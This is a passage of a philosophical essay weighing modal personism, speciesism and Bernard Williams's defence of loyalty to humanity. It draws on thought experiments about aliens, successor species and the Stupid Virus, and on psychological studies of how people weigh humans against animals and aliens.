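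McMahan admits that this view of identity is controversial, and he grants Kagan's assumptions in his other objections. The official definition does not count a healthy newborn as a modal person, because she is a potential person, but it does count the infant without cerebral hemispheres. That infant seems to have a higher status than the healthy newborn, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan had allowed that a being with sufficiently greater mental capacities might count for more than a modal person. He gives a better answer in his 2019 book, where potential capacities can also raise status.

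Counting the potential to become a person toward moral status creates a problem about abortion. Late in pregnancy, a fetus may be only a few years from becoming a person, while an adult with equally limited mental capacities may have lost that chance long ago. If closeness to personhood raises status, the fetus counts for more than the adult, and a late abortion might be worse than killing the adult. McMahan expects most people to find this highly counterintuitive. Some opponents of abortion would welcome a high status for the fetus, but few would want to rank a disabled adult below it.

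Dogs are also a problem for modal personism. McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog that make its brain grow until, after several years, it is a person. DeGrazia argues that it would still be the same dog, just as you are the same individual as the newborn you once were, who wasn't a person either. So if such a treatment existed, any ordinary dog could become a person.

Kagan can reply that today's dogs are only very weak modal persons, because a world with a treatment that raises dogs' intelligence is so different from ours. That reply fails once the treatment is common. Lloyd imagines a world where most puppies get it, but Rover misses out because of a mix-up at the vet's. On Kagan's view, Rover would have a higher status because he could have had the treatment. Jaquet imagines that in 2040 researchers successfully test a treatment of this kind on fish, but doctors then use it only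 on humans. All fish could then have been persons. Jaquet thinks we would still give their interests the same weight as before, since their minds would be no different.

One might answer that a fetus will develop by itself, while a dog needs outside help, but McMahan thinks this distinction is only a matter of degree.

### Does it matter what someone could have been?

These cases would be less damaging if Kagan had a convincing explanation of why lost possibilities raise status. He hopes that modal personhood will prove to be part of "a more general account of modal goods". As a hint of such an account, he says that when something good fails to happen, how much it is rational to regret it may depend on how easily it could have happened.

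DeGrazia agrees that we can deeply regret the accident that kept the woman from becoming a person, but we can do so without concluding that it gives her a higher status. An American football fan will be more upset if the last kick of the game bounces off the goalpost than if it misses by a wide margin, but the team gets no points in either case. The comparison isn't perfect, because points are a reward for success in a game and moral status is not a reward. But it shows that a near miss can justify regret without justifying anything more.

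DeGrazia also applies Kagan's reasoning to the ability to feel. If that ability gives a being moral status, then perhaps a being that could have had it should have some status too. But some mice might lose all function in the cerebrum in the womb, before they can feel anything. It's odd to think that such a mouse has moral status because it could have developed the ability to suffer, since it has no suffering to weigh.

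Another of his cases has two infants who lack cerebral hemispheres, one because of a mishap in the womb and the other because of his genes. If our genes are essential to us, only the first could have been a person. Modal personism then gives the first infant a higher status, although neither will ever be conscious. Jaquet describes two equally impaired adults, Grace and Jane, of whom only Jane is impaired because of her genes. None of the people he asked shared Kagan's intuition that Grace matters much more. Kagan can avoid these results by denying that our genes are essential to us. But then whether Jane has a higher status than a pig depends on a disputed point about identity, which seems a strange basis for deciding how to treat her.

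In *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, Roberts doubts that Kagan can get beyond "brute intuition". Lloyd looks for a rationale on Kagan's behalf. He thinks the most promising one is that the bad luck of an accident should not be able to deprive someone of most of their moral status, but he finds three problems with it.

If bad luck means narrowly missing out, a child whose parents lost a fortune just before her birth is unluckier than a child whose family has been poor for generations. Lloyd thinks that sense of "unlucky" has no moral importance, and that both children have an equal claim to help. Kagan would give a dog a much higher status if a genetic fluke gave it the mind of a typical human, so a defender of the luck rationale also has to explain why good luck can change someone's status so much when bad luck can't.

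Lloyd also explains away the feeling that narrowly missing a benefit is worse than never having had a chance at it. Someone who is out buying coffee when Bill Gates visits her office and hands out $100 bills will probably be annoyed. But Lloyd thinks that if she is calm enough not to mind, she is no worse off than if Gates had never come. The woman with brain damage is like the calm office worker, since she probably has no idea what she missed.

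### The species norm and the Superchimp

Singer thinks Kagan's view is one that natural law ethicists have long defended, that your interests count for more if typical adults of your species are persons. Kieran Setiya discusses this species-norm view in his essay *Humanism*, and Cohen's claim that "the issue is one of kind" is an earlier version of it.

The two views are easy to confuse because they agree about most humans. Under the species-norm view, the woman with brain damage gets her status from what other humans are like, while under modal personism she gets it from what could have happened to her. If Jane's genes are essential to her, the species-norm view protects her but modal personism does not.

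In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) imagines a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee who receives gene therapy as a newborn and develops mental powers like those of a human child. If only the norm for his species matters, he has the same status as any other chimpanzee, however well he can think. If brain damage then leaves him with the abilities of an ordinary chimpanzee, nothing is wrong with him by that norm, although he has lost most of his mental life. Kagan's view seems to fit the case better, because it takes account of what the Superchimp himself can do and could have done.

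A defender of the species norm could say that either having a person's abilities or belonging to a species of persons is enough for full status. The Superchimp would then have full status before his injury. But this reply does not help with a case from Lloyd, in which someone edits human genes so that humanity splits into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who can't have fertile children together. By an astronomically unlikely coincidence, mutations leave every A-human in the next generation with a severe, heritable cognitive impairment. A few B-humans are born with the same impairment. On the species-norm view, the impaired B-humans have a higher status than the impaired A-humans, because most other B-humans can reason. Kagan can say that the impaired humans in both species have the same status, because they would all have been persons without the mutations.

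### What people believe about humans, aliens and animals

Kagan's claim about Superman is about what most people think, and psychologists have tested something close to it. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies. Earlier research had found that people are more willing to help humans than animals, even after accounting for the different mental capacities people attribute to each. In the new studies, the researchers described humans, animals and aliens with equal abilities and asked participants whom to help.

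One study, with a final sample of 214 participants, described two alien species, the Atlans and the Bredlans, with mental abilities as advanced as ours. Participants considered whether a rescuer should help a human or an Atlan. When the rescuer was human, 55.8% said he should help the human, 43.2% said he should toss a coin, and 1.0% said he should help the Atlan. So a little over half gave the human priority over the Atlan. Atlans are much like Superman, except that he looks human and people already know and like him.

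Jaquet relies on a different study, in which 559 people chose between a human and either an Atlan or a monkey. When typical Atlans had advanced minds, 55.1% favored the human, 36.4% tossed a coin and 8.6% favored the Atlan. With monkeys, 85.3% favored the human. The animals were monkeys, and the typical monkey in the study had a basic mind, but Jaquet describes them as apes with mental abilities similar to ours. The percentages also average over four dilemmas, including one where the human had advanced abilities and the other being had basic ones. Both problems make the results weaker evidence about non-human persons than Jaquet suggests.

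The same study comes close to a direct test of modal personism. Some participants read about a severely disabled Atlan whose species normally has advanced minds, and others about an equally limited Atlan typical of its species. The first Atlan could more easily have been a person, so modal personists should give it more weight. Participants rated their choice between an Atlan and an equally limited human on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the Atlan), where 4 meant tossing a coin. The averages were 3.02 for the disabled Atlan and 2.77 for the typical one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result counts equally against the claim that most people accept the species-norm view. Caviola and colleagues caution that they did not check what participants assumed about the abilities of untypical individuals.

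Results with chimpanzees are harder to interpret. In a study of 250 people, 77.2% would save a human with limited mental capacities before a chimpanzee with the same capacities, but both a speciesist and a modal personist would do this. A study of 253 people is more informative because it included chimpanzees with enhanced minds. Mental capacity affected participants' choices, but species affected them more. When the chimpanzee and the human had equal abilities, 70.0% favored the human. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, 53.3% still favored the human, 17.8% thought either choice equally right and 28.9% favored the chimpanzee.

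Kagan may still be partly right, because the participants who favored the human may have thought only that every species should look after its own. When the rescuer was an Atlan who had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, 71.8% of participants said that the Atlan should toss a coin, and only 18.2% said that it should help the human. Kagan distinguishes the view that humans simply count for more from the view that humans should count for more *to us*, and he denies that most people hold either. The studies suggest that, where all the beings are persons, he is right about the first view, but most people do hold the second.

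But even if everyone gave Superman's interests full weight, we might still be speciesists. Jaquet imagines a white woman, Barb, who is rude to a Black cashier but says she can't be a racist because she thinks Asians and Latinos matter as much as white people. She is obviously still a racist. Similarly, someone can respect intelligent aliens and be biased against pigs. Another of the 2022 studies gives this some support. Its 249 participants thought that typical Atlans and typical monkeys had roughly equal mental capacities, yet 57% were willing to harm a monkey to help a human and only 35.1% were willing to harm an Atlan.

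Kagan might say that people use species as a rough guide to personhood. Jaquet tests this idea by imagining glasses that make persons glow, which would be a more reliable guide. If personhood were all we cared about, we would put on the glasses and start treating humans who didn't glow as we now treat animals. Jaquet thinks almost nobody would, and he suspects that people mention reason and self-awareness mainly to justify a preference they already have. His example is more effective against simple personism than against Kagan's view, since many of the humans who didn't glow would be modal persons.

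Children favor humans less than adults do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave 622 adults and children aged five to nine a choice between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Most of the children would save ten pigs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's.

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether children care less than adults about species or less about intelligence. They told participants about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less smart. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. A score of −1 meant saving the person, 0 meant "cannot decide" and 1 meant saving the monkey. When a smart person was in one boat and an equally smart monkey in the other, the average was −0.62 for 64 American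 adults and −0.14 for 58 American children. In Spain, it was −0.60 for 91 adults and −0.18 for 94 children. The psychologists conclude that children are less speciesist than adults, at least in these two countries. Adults could still be right, since people also correct mistakes as they grow up. But a philosopher who relies on the adult intuition should consider that adults may have acquired it from a society that eats animals.

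### Successors with full status

Modal personism gives status to individuals, so *Homo sapiens* as a species has none, and belonging to it doesn't raise a human's status. Successors to humanity who are persons have full status, as Superman does. If one of their children suffers brain damage before birth, that child is a modal person and counts for more than an animal with a similar mind. Humans who survived without the power to reason might also have a higher status than animals, but each would have it as an individual.

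Anyone who accepts that additional good lives make the world better can use Kagan's rule to compare whole futures by multiplying each being's lifetime well-being by their status and adding up the results. If our successors had the same status as humans, were as numerous, and had equally good lives, the total would be the same as for a human future.

If the successors had greater mental capacities than ours, the total might even favor them. A person's greater capacities are part of why she counts for more than a dog, and it isn't obvious why status should stop rising at the human level. If each successor had a status of, say, 1.5 to a human's 1, their future would be worth one and a half times as much as an equally happy human one. Many people who accept the rule for humans and dogs may be less willing to accept that it can rank others above humans.

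Like Singer's principle, modal personism is compatible with the species having final value but does not support that idea. Some people think a human should rescue the human, while an Atlan should toss a coin between a human and a Bredlan. Modal personism cannot account for this view, because Kagan holds that a being's status is the same whoever the rescuer is. If they are right, humans have a partial reason to favor one another, and a similar reason, which the successors would not share, might justify humans in wanting their own species to continue.

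## Benevolent aliens who would remove us: Williams's defense

Bernard Williams gave the best defense of the idea that humans have a partial reason to side with humans, in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. The lecture ends with a story about aliens who are wiser and kinder than we are and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thinks being human is reason enough for people who want to resist such aliens.

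### Important to us

For centuries people thought that humans mattered to the universe. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated humans as splendid, and Martin Luther thought them hideously fallen, but both believed the human condition was a central concern of God's. Williams finds the same assumption in modern writers who feel crushed by the size of the universe. When Bertrand Russell lamented how tiny and short-lived we are, he still seemed to imagine a cosmic scale of importance on which humans score close to zero. Williams thinks there is no such scale, so humans can't rank high or low on it.

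That leaves our own point of view, from which humans matter a great deal. Williams gives the example of a burning building. As soon as we hear that human beings are trapped inside, we send all the help we can, without first asking whether they can reason or plan for the future. He thinks this shows only that humans are more important to us, and doesn't commit us to the old belief that they are more important, period.

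Critics also object that "it's a human being" is no more a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that racists and sexists have seldom treated race or sex as a reason in itself. At first they simply discriminated. When someone demanded a justification, they said that Black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, which would have been relevant if it had been true. People who favor humans usually give no further reason. They could cite language or science, but it is hard to see how our having languages justifies spraying insects that eat our crops. We would have to add that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for insects to. Williams, who finds insects "truly wonderful", thinks this claim relies on the cosmic scale again.

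Williams admits that a preference can be a prejudice even if no one offers excuses for it. But he sees another difference between racism and favoring humans. A white man who thinks the only question about Black people is how whites should treat them is already prejudiced, because Black people can ask questions and make demands of their own. Other animals can't, so the only question there could be about them is how we should treat them.

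### Why should personhood matter?

Personists replace "human" with a list of properties, such as rationality and self-awareness, and check each individual for them. Williams then asks them why those properties should bear on whether we may kill a creature, if being human doesn't.

A personist might say that we prize these properties and would hate to lose them. We do, but we also prize human beings. If she says instead that the world is simply better for containing rational and self-aware beings, Williams thinks she too is relying on the cosmic scale, along with the flattering thought that the properties most of us happen to have are "being cheered on by the universe".

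If he is right, a personist can't take the value of persons for granted while demanding special proof of the value of the species, because both values would come from what humans care about. But two concerns can have the same source without being equally good. Many societies have cared about family honor, and plenty of people raised to care about it have given it up after thinking about what it does to daughters. Personists also have an argument about killing that Williams doesn't address here. A victim's self-awareness helps explain what she loses by dying, and her belonging to *Homo sapiens* doesn't seem to explain any further loss.

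### The observer who takes on all suffering

Singer would not give either of the personist's answers, because he thinks what ultimately matters is how well or badly things go for beings that can feel. Utilitarians like him often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and favors nobody. In the simplest version, the observer takes on all the suffering in the world equally and wants as little of it as possible. Most of us care less about suffering the further away it is, and the observer is supposed to correct that bias.

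Williams has two objections. The observer would notice how much suffering animals inflict on one another, and would presumably want us to do something about it. Williams thinks there is something crazy about the idea of policing nature. (McMahan disagrees. In a 2010 newspaper column, he was inclined to think that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct.)

Williams's other objection is that utilitarians haven't considered what it would be like to be the observer. Anyone who felt every creature's pain, even for a few seconds, would be in an unendurable nightmare. If we let that experience guide us, he says, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could", and any other planet with as much suffering on it.

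Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that this applies only to someone who counts suffering and ignores happiness. Singer has always counted both, and he thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted both to destroy the Earth. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams. He thinks the observer would be so tormented that feeling the world's pleasures too would be little consolation. He compares this to a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says no.

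Grau explains why no sane human could do what the observer does, but this doesn't show that the Earth would be better off destroyed, or that Singer must think so. A nurse who felt every pain on her ward might wish that the ward would vanish, but she would be wrong to conclude that her patients' lives weren't worth living. Singer can drop the requirement to feel everything and ask only that we count everyone's interests.

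Williams's more modest point still stands. He thinks our concern for animals is itself a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests, and that we should extend it as part of human life instead of seeking a justification from outside it. Singer could agree about where the concern comes from and still ask us to apply it consistently.

### Four kinds of alien

No creature on Earth can argue with us about how we treat it. Williams imagines some that could.

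Williams begins with hostile invaders, like those in the film *Independence Day*. If they came to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to debate their rights. We would defend ourselves, as we would against a tiger.

The next aliens are benevolent but revolting. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live with us "rather closely". Some philosophers would say that their kindness, unlike their looks, matters morally. Williams asks what we should do if they also want, unaggressively, to make the world more disgusting by our standards, and we never get used to it.

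The next aliens to arrive are managers, who are reasonably good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. In their experience, too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability and destruction, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Humans would disagree about this offer. Williams calls those who accept it on principle *collaborators* and those who reject it *resisters*. The resisters, whom he compares to Basque separatists, might march under the banner "Defend humanity". "Basque" is not an ethical concept, but loyalty to one's own people is, and so is loyalty to one's own species. Williams thinks we already use the concept of loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have not needed to spell it out, because no other species on Earth can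 appeal to a loyalty of its own.

The collaborators might appeal to moral principles that any rational being could share, including the aliens. Williams points out that such principles wouldn't necessarily tell two very different species how to live together. They might have to settle for signing a non-aggression pact and keeping their distance. But he grants that the shared principles favor the collaborators if the two species do live together and the managers are right that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice.

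In the last version, the aliens study our history and conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, so things here will never improve until we are removed. Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would think this, or that collaborators would have to agree. But he doesn't see how collaborators who were reluctant to agree could be sure that their reluctance wasn't, by their own standards, one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

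Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if there were none, he argues, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict.

Savulescu tries to avoid that conclusion by arguing that self-interest is a source of reasons separate from morality, so people might have most reason to resist even if resisting were morally wrong. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone with universal principles could defend resistance on moral grounds. Elsewhere in his essay, Savulescu accepts that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

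### Can loyalty to a species be justified?

Savulescu also thinks that Williams exaggerates the difference between racism and favoring humans, since a racist could drop all his theories about intelligence and treat "he's white" as a reason that needs no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have in fact worked, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's objection. If the racist's preference is no better without those theories, then the fact that our preference for humans doesn't rely on such theories doesn't count in its favor.

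Cora Diamond, an American philosopher whose work on animals Grau draws on, thinks that critics have misunderstood the lecture. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), she connects it with Williams's wider criticisms of moral theory. On this reading, he doubts that our loyalties need to be justified by any general rule, so he isn't proposing a rule that loyalty to one's group is always good, which would indeed justify the racist's loyalty too. We would have to judge each loyalty by what it involves, and Williams himself mentions the lies and violence that often go with loyalty to an ethnic group.

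We let doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of permanently unconscious humans, and Savulescu takes this to show that what we really value is personhood. Grau doubts that disconnecting a tube shows that we don't value the patient's life, and he responds with Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A human corpse isn't a person and can't suffer, so personism alone doesn't explain why we treat it so differently from a dead cow.

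A more theoretical dispute concerns what reasons are. Savulescu thinks that pain gives us a reason to relieve it because pain is bad, whether or not we care. If reasons depended on what we care about, he says, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to start. Williams did hold that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates them. Grau points out that, for Williams, this starting point includes loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as present desires, and that deliberation can change it. So a cold father has a reason to care about his son if he could reasonably come to care. Grau adds that if some reasons don't depend on motivation at all, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. That possibility keeps Williams's conclusion open, but it gives nobody an argument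 for it. (Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu. To the charge that species boundaries are arbitrary, Grau answers that Williams means the everyday idea of a human being and not a category from taxonomy.)

Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, objects that having a concept of species loyalty doesn't show that we ought to keep it, since it could be a leftover from a less enlightened time. He suggests that humans might deserve protection because of what they have built up over generations, such as science, art, schools and hospitals. That would be a good reason to save humans before other animals on Earth. But Williams's aliens have presumably built up even more, so this reason helps least against them. To use it there, we would have to say that our achievements are irreplaceable, and then the achievements themselves would be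 what mattered, regardless of who looked after them.

Williams supervised McMahan's doctorate, and for years McMahan assumed that his teacher must have good arguments for eating meat. In the memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan calls the lecture "a profound disappointment" and makes two objections. One is that special ties strengthen our reasons to help people much more than our reasons not to harm them. You have a much stronger reason to save your own child than a stranger's, but your reason not to kill a stranger's child is almost as strong as your reason not to kill your own. So a tie to other humans could justify helping them first, but not killing or tormenting animals.

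This objection is stronger against the defense of meat-eating that McMahan expected than against what Williams wrote. Williams said opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies toward animals. The resisters in his story are also defending themselves. The objection would matter if humans could survive only by driving peaceful aliens off their land, because loyalty to our species wouldn't make that permissible.

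McMahan's other objection is that Williams never asks how important the tie of species is. You have a much stronger reason to protect your own child than a stranger, but not a much stronger reason to protect a stranger who shares your nationality than one who doesn't. As in his earlier work, McMahan puts sharing a species on the same level as sharing a race, and Williams gives no argument for placing it higher.

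### A relation, not a merit

*Slandering Speciesism* offers such an argument, starting from the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us. The rule is incomplete until we know which others it covers, and to specify them, each of us needs a category that we belong to. The paper proposes our species because it explains more about us than any other category, including how we perceive, what we feel and how we live together.

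On this view, you are tied to other humans because they are the same kind of being as you, not because of any admirable quality they have. "My kind" works like "my mother", which refers to a different woman depending on who is speaking. An alien who reasoned the same way would have the same tie to others of its own kind.

The paper defends a form of speciesism that doesn't rank humans above other persons. Being human is enough for full moral standing, but it isn't necessary, and the paper claims that hardly anyone has ever thought it was. *Star Wars* audiences readily accept the aliens in the cantina as moral equals. If we met aliens who could make agreements and take responsibility for keeping them, we would have to treat them as equals. We would probably have to treat their infants and disabled members as equals too, since the aliens would care about them much as we care about ours.

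*Understanding Speciesism*, a companion paper, rejects the claim that biological relations can't matter morally. It calls this a hasty generalization from race and sex, because almost every moral code treats being someone's mother or brother as important. It also argues that favoring humans isn't merely self-serving, because it requires healthy adults to make enormous sacrifices for humans who may never be able to repay them.

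Jaquet's case of the adopted child weakens the comparison with family. Even if belonging to *Homo sapiens* explains more about you than anything else, the golden rule could still refer to a wider category. Only persons can follow the rule, so "other persons" seems a natural way to complete it, and the paper's own account of what we would owe to aliens relies on the idea of a person.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a more modest tie. They define a partial reason as one that would not exist without the attachment behind it. They then vary Williams's burning building. If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, learning that they are there seems much less likely to make us send all the help we can. If one room holds a permanently unconscious human and another a kindly alien who is a person, they think you must save the alien. But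 if both are persons, it is at least plausible that you are permitted to save the human.

They suggest the reason might be our shared history, since only humans went through the part of it in which our distinctive abilities developed. Such a reason would be weak, applying only once we had met the duties we owe to every person, human or not. Still, Savulescu is one of the three, so even Williams's most persistent critic allows that there may be some justification for loyalty to our species. This version also fits the preference for humans over Atlans in the psychological studies.

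### Death, assimilation and a quiet end

Loyalty to humans differs from regret at the end of the species, but the alien story makes them hard to tell apart. The word "removed" suggests killing, and the alien managers threaten our way of life.

Personists can object to the killing, and those who believe in rights can say that nobody may kill billions of persons to make things better. To test whether loyalty to *Homo sapiens* plays any part in our objection, suppose the wise aliens wanted to remove the Bredlans instead, the other imaginary species from the psychologists' studies. Most of us would think the Bredlans were entitled to fight back, although we have no tie to them.

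So Williams's dilemma is hardest for utilitarians, who sum everyone's gains and losses and may have to accept the aliens' verdict. Others who hold universal principles can reject that verdict, because a right not to be killed can be as universal as a duty to reduce suffering. That right gives them the moral defense of resistance that Grau thought Savulescu had failed to give, and the defense doesn't rely on any reference to the human species.

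The managers, by contrast, would leave every human alive but take away our independence and parts of our culture without asking. A human empire could do the same to the Basques, who would then have the same complaint against members of their own species. Williams notices that a people can disappear through intermarriage, whereas humans couldn't have children with aliens. Even if the managers succeeded completely, *Homo sapiens* would survive with different customs and beliefs, so anyone horrified by that prospect is worried about freedom or culture rather than the species.

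To test whether losing the species matters in itself, we need a gentler story. Suppose the aliens don't want to manage or remove us. They settle nearby and live good lives. Over the next few centuries humans gradually stop having children, under no pressure from anyone, and the last humans die in old age with alien friends beside them. The aliens have learned our languages, play our music and look after our libraries. Enough of them are born to keep the total number of persons the same. Nobody has died early or lost a way of life against their will, but *Homo sapiens* is gone.

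It isn't obvious that Williams gives us a reason to regret humanity's quiet end. There is nobody to resist, and the special consideration he describes is for individual human beings, like the people in the burning building. You can be loyal to every human alive without minding if no more are born. Members of a veterans' association may be devoted to one another without wanting another war to supply new members. Basque separatists are different, since they usually want there to be Basques long after their own deaths. Williams speaks of "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species". To regret the quiet end, you need an attachment like the separatists', which includes wanting the group to go on. Many people do feel this way about humanity, but Williams's examples don't show that everyone should.

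The political philosopher G. A. Cohen comes closer to a reason for regret. As Pugh and colleagues explain, he thought it reasonable to keep some things because of our relationship to them, even when we could replace them with something better. A family might keep a battered dining table because a much-loved grandfather built it. Cohen thought we have a similar reason to preserve human beings, namely "that they are us". This applies to the quiet end as well as to an invasion, because the aliens could be good replacements and still not be us. But Cohen also accepted that a replacement can be so much better that we ought to welcome it, while still mourning what it replaces.

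### When no humans are left

A neighbor can see why the family keeps the table without wanting it himself. Similarly, the aliens could understand why humans wanted their species to last. While some humans still cared, the aliens would have some reason to take those feelings into account, as McMahan's Martians would. But unless the aliens had formed an attachment of their own, they need not think that the world had lost anything they valued when the last human died.

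This affects how we compare a future with humans to one with only successors. If there is no cosmic point of view, V(both) − V(only persons) doesn't have a single value. It could be positive for a human who is attached to the species and zero for an alien who isn't, and no measurement could show that either was mistaken. Williams would say the same about the value of persons. He approves of Nietzsche's fable in which clever creatures on a small planet invent knowledge and then die out, and it is as though nothing had happened.

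If a partial reason exists only as long as the attachment does, nobody will have this one after the last human dies. People alive today can still have a reason to prevent a future without humans, just as a dying father has a reason to provide for his daughter even though she will need the money only when he is gone.

They can also judge that future by their own standards. *Slandering Speciesism* suggests that "red" means, roughly, looking red to a normal human in normal circumstances. In that sense, ripe tomatoes would still be red in a world without humans, because we are applying our concept to that world from ours. We can call that world worse in much the same way. The aliens could learn what we meant by "worse", as they could with "red", but that wouldn't give them a reason to care.

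The quiet end is harder for Williams, because the humans in it don't mind. On his account of reasons, they have a reason to continue the species only if they could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from things they already care about. They might, for example, care about their ancestors' hopes and come to see having children as a way of honoring them. But if nothing they care about would lead them to that conclusion, they have no such reason, and the partial reason will have disappeared before the species does. We can hope now that our descendants never become so indifferent, but if they do, Williams gives us no grounds for saying they are mistaken.

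## Humans who have lost the power to reason

In the last section's gentler story, the species ended and persons carried on. Finneron-Burns imagines the reverse, in which a virus spreads around the Earth and takes away everyone's ability to reason. People go on eating, sleeping and having children, but they can no longer speak a complex language, make art or music, or discover anything. She calls this scenario the Stupid Virus and mentions other possible causes, such as depending so heavily on technology that we lose our intelligence. In reality most of the victims would starve, since nobody could run a farm, but the case is more useful if we suppose they all get enough to eat.

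Humans who have lost the power to reason are still *Homo sapiens*. They descend from us, and they could have children with us if any of us were left. But they are not persons, so their world belongs in the "only the species" cell of the table.

### Three companions to the virus

Finneron-Burns describes two more scenarios in which the species survives but something else is lost. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. Utilitarians who add up happiness would say that a few happy lives are better than none. She suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and doubts that anyone working to prevent extinction would be satisfied that a few happy people had survived. In Hell on Earth, there are plenty of people but all of them have wretched lives, perhaps because of a ruined climate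 or a totalitarian world government.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, also imagines humans living in separate generations, one after another, with none knowing that the previous one existed. We might imagine machines that raise the children and hide all the evidence. Each generation has to invent writing and arithmetic again, and nobody reads a book from an earlier generation. Frick says the species survives here but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

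| Scenario | What the humans lack | Are they persons? |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid Virus | Reason, complex language, art and science | No |
| Last Man Standing | Enough people to rebuild | Yes |
| Hell on Earth | Lives worth living | Yes |
| Frick's generations | Any knowledge of those who came before | Yes |

The virus scenario is the only one of the four in which our species survives but human persons do not. Most of us still find the other three bleak, so we evidently want more from the future than the survival of human persons. We also want there to be enough of them, with good lives and some memory of the past. Nonhuman successors could have all of that or none of it, and if their lives were wretched, they would be no improvement on wretched humans.

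### What the survivors are worth

Losing your reason to the virus would be much like dying, and that would be terrible whatever you think about species. We can set that harm aside by comparing the world several centuries later, when nobody alive has ever been able to reason, with an Earth where humans have died out and left no successors.

Singer's principle of equal consideration gives these humans' pains and pleasures the same weight as ours. If their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and if additional good lives make the world better, their world is better than one without them. But the same number of equally contented chimpanzees would be just as good. And if the humans spend much of their lives in pain because nobody can pull a tooth or set a bone, it might be better if they died out. Even if they were fairly content, the virus would be a disaster, because each life would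 contain less good than before. Lloyd, who also gives humans and animals equal status, points out that our mental capacities let us build friendships, acquire systematic knowledge and express ourselves far beyond what any mouse can do.

Williams's loyalty to human beings seems to extend fully to the victims. If your sister caught the virus, she would still be your sister, and we would still send help to a burning building full of infected people. But to want more such humans in the future, we would need an attachment like the Basque separatist's. A separatist would hardly feel that the cause had succeeded if there would always be Basques but none of them would ever again speak Basque or any other language. If we feel the same about humans, our attachment isn't only to the species. In any case, we have this attachment today, but nobody in the later world could have it, because nobody there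 would have the concept of a species.

Some people have reason to judge the virus more harshly. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes them in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage Finneron-Burns quotes. They see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts and moral progress toward a just worldwide community. They think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. Finneron-Burns concludes that they should consider the virus no better than extinction, since it would prevent the same achievements.

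She is right if the loss is permanent. If these humans might evolve the ability to reason again, their survival would preserve a chance of regaining the ideal goods, and someone who cares about those goods would have a reason to prefer the virus to extinction. But this would make the species useful without giving it final value, and successors who were already writing symphonies would be more useful.

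Finneron-Burns thinks most people would regard human extinction as uniquely bad. She also observes that without our special abilities we would not really differ from other animal species. Many people regret it when an animal species disappears, and some readers will think unreasoning humans are worth keeping for the same reason tigers are. But the value we share with tigers can't explain why human extinction would seem uniquely bad.

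### Could they have been persons?

According to modal personism, someone who could have been a person counts for more than an animal with a similar mind. After the virus, some generations may meet this condition and others may not.

Kagan can easily give adults who catch the virus a higher status than chimpanzees with the same abilities. These adults were persons until they caught it, so they clearly could have been persons now.

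Their children are harder, and the answer depends on how the virus works. Suppose that it infects every child after conception and damages a brain that would otherwise have developed normally. Then each child could have been a person if she had escaped infection, and this is as true after a thousand years as after ten. (On McMahan's view of identity, this holds only if she was already conscious when the damage came.)

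Suppose instead that the virus alters eggs and sperm, so that children inherit the defect. A child could then have been a person only if that same child could have existed without the defect. McMahan warns against confusing this with the question of whether someone can lose her reason and still exist. A woman who catches the virus does continue to exist, but it doesn't follow that her daughter, who had the defect from conception, could have been conceived without it. A healthy embryo might have grown into a different girl. McMahan makes the converse claim that an adult with normal abilities would never have existed without some of the genes that shaped his brain. By the same reasoning, the daughter could not have been a person.

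If so, modal personism gives the mother a much higher status than the daughter. The mother has the status of someone who could have been a person, while the daughter, on the intuition Kagan reported in 2016, has only the status of an animal with a similar mind. With the invented numbers used earlier, relieving ten units of pain would count as 8 for the mother and 2 for the daughter, even though neither can think any better than the other.

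Kagan can close the gap by denying that our genes are essential to us, as he is inclined to do. The daughter could then have been a person if her genes had been slightly different. The same reasoning gives a high status to Lloyd's A-humans, a whole generation born with a heritable impairment. But their parents could reason, and they would have had normal minds themselves without an extraordinary coincidence of mutations. Children born fifty generations after the virus, by contrast, inherit the defect from their parents.

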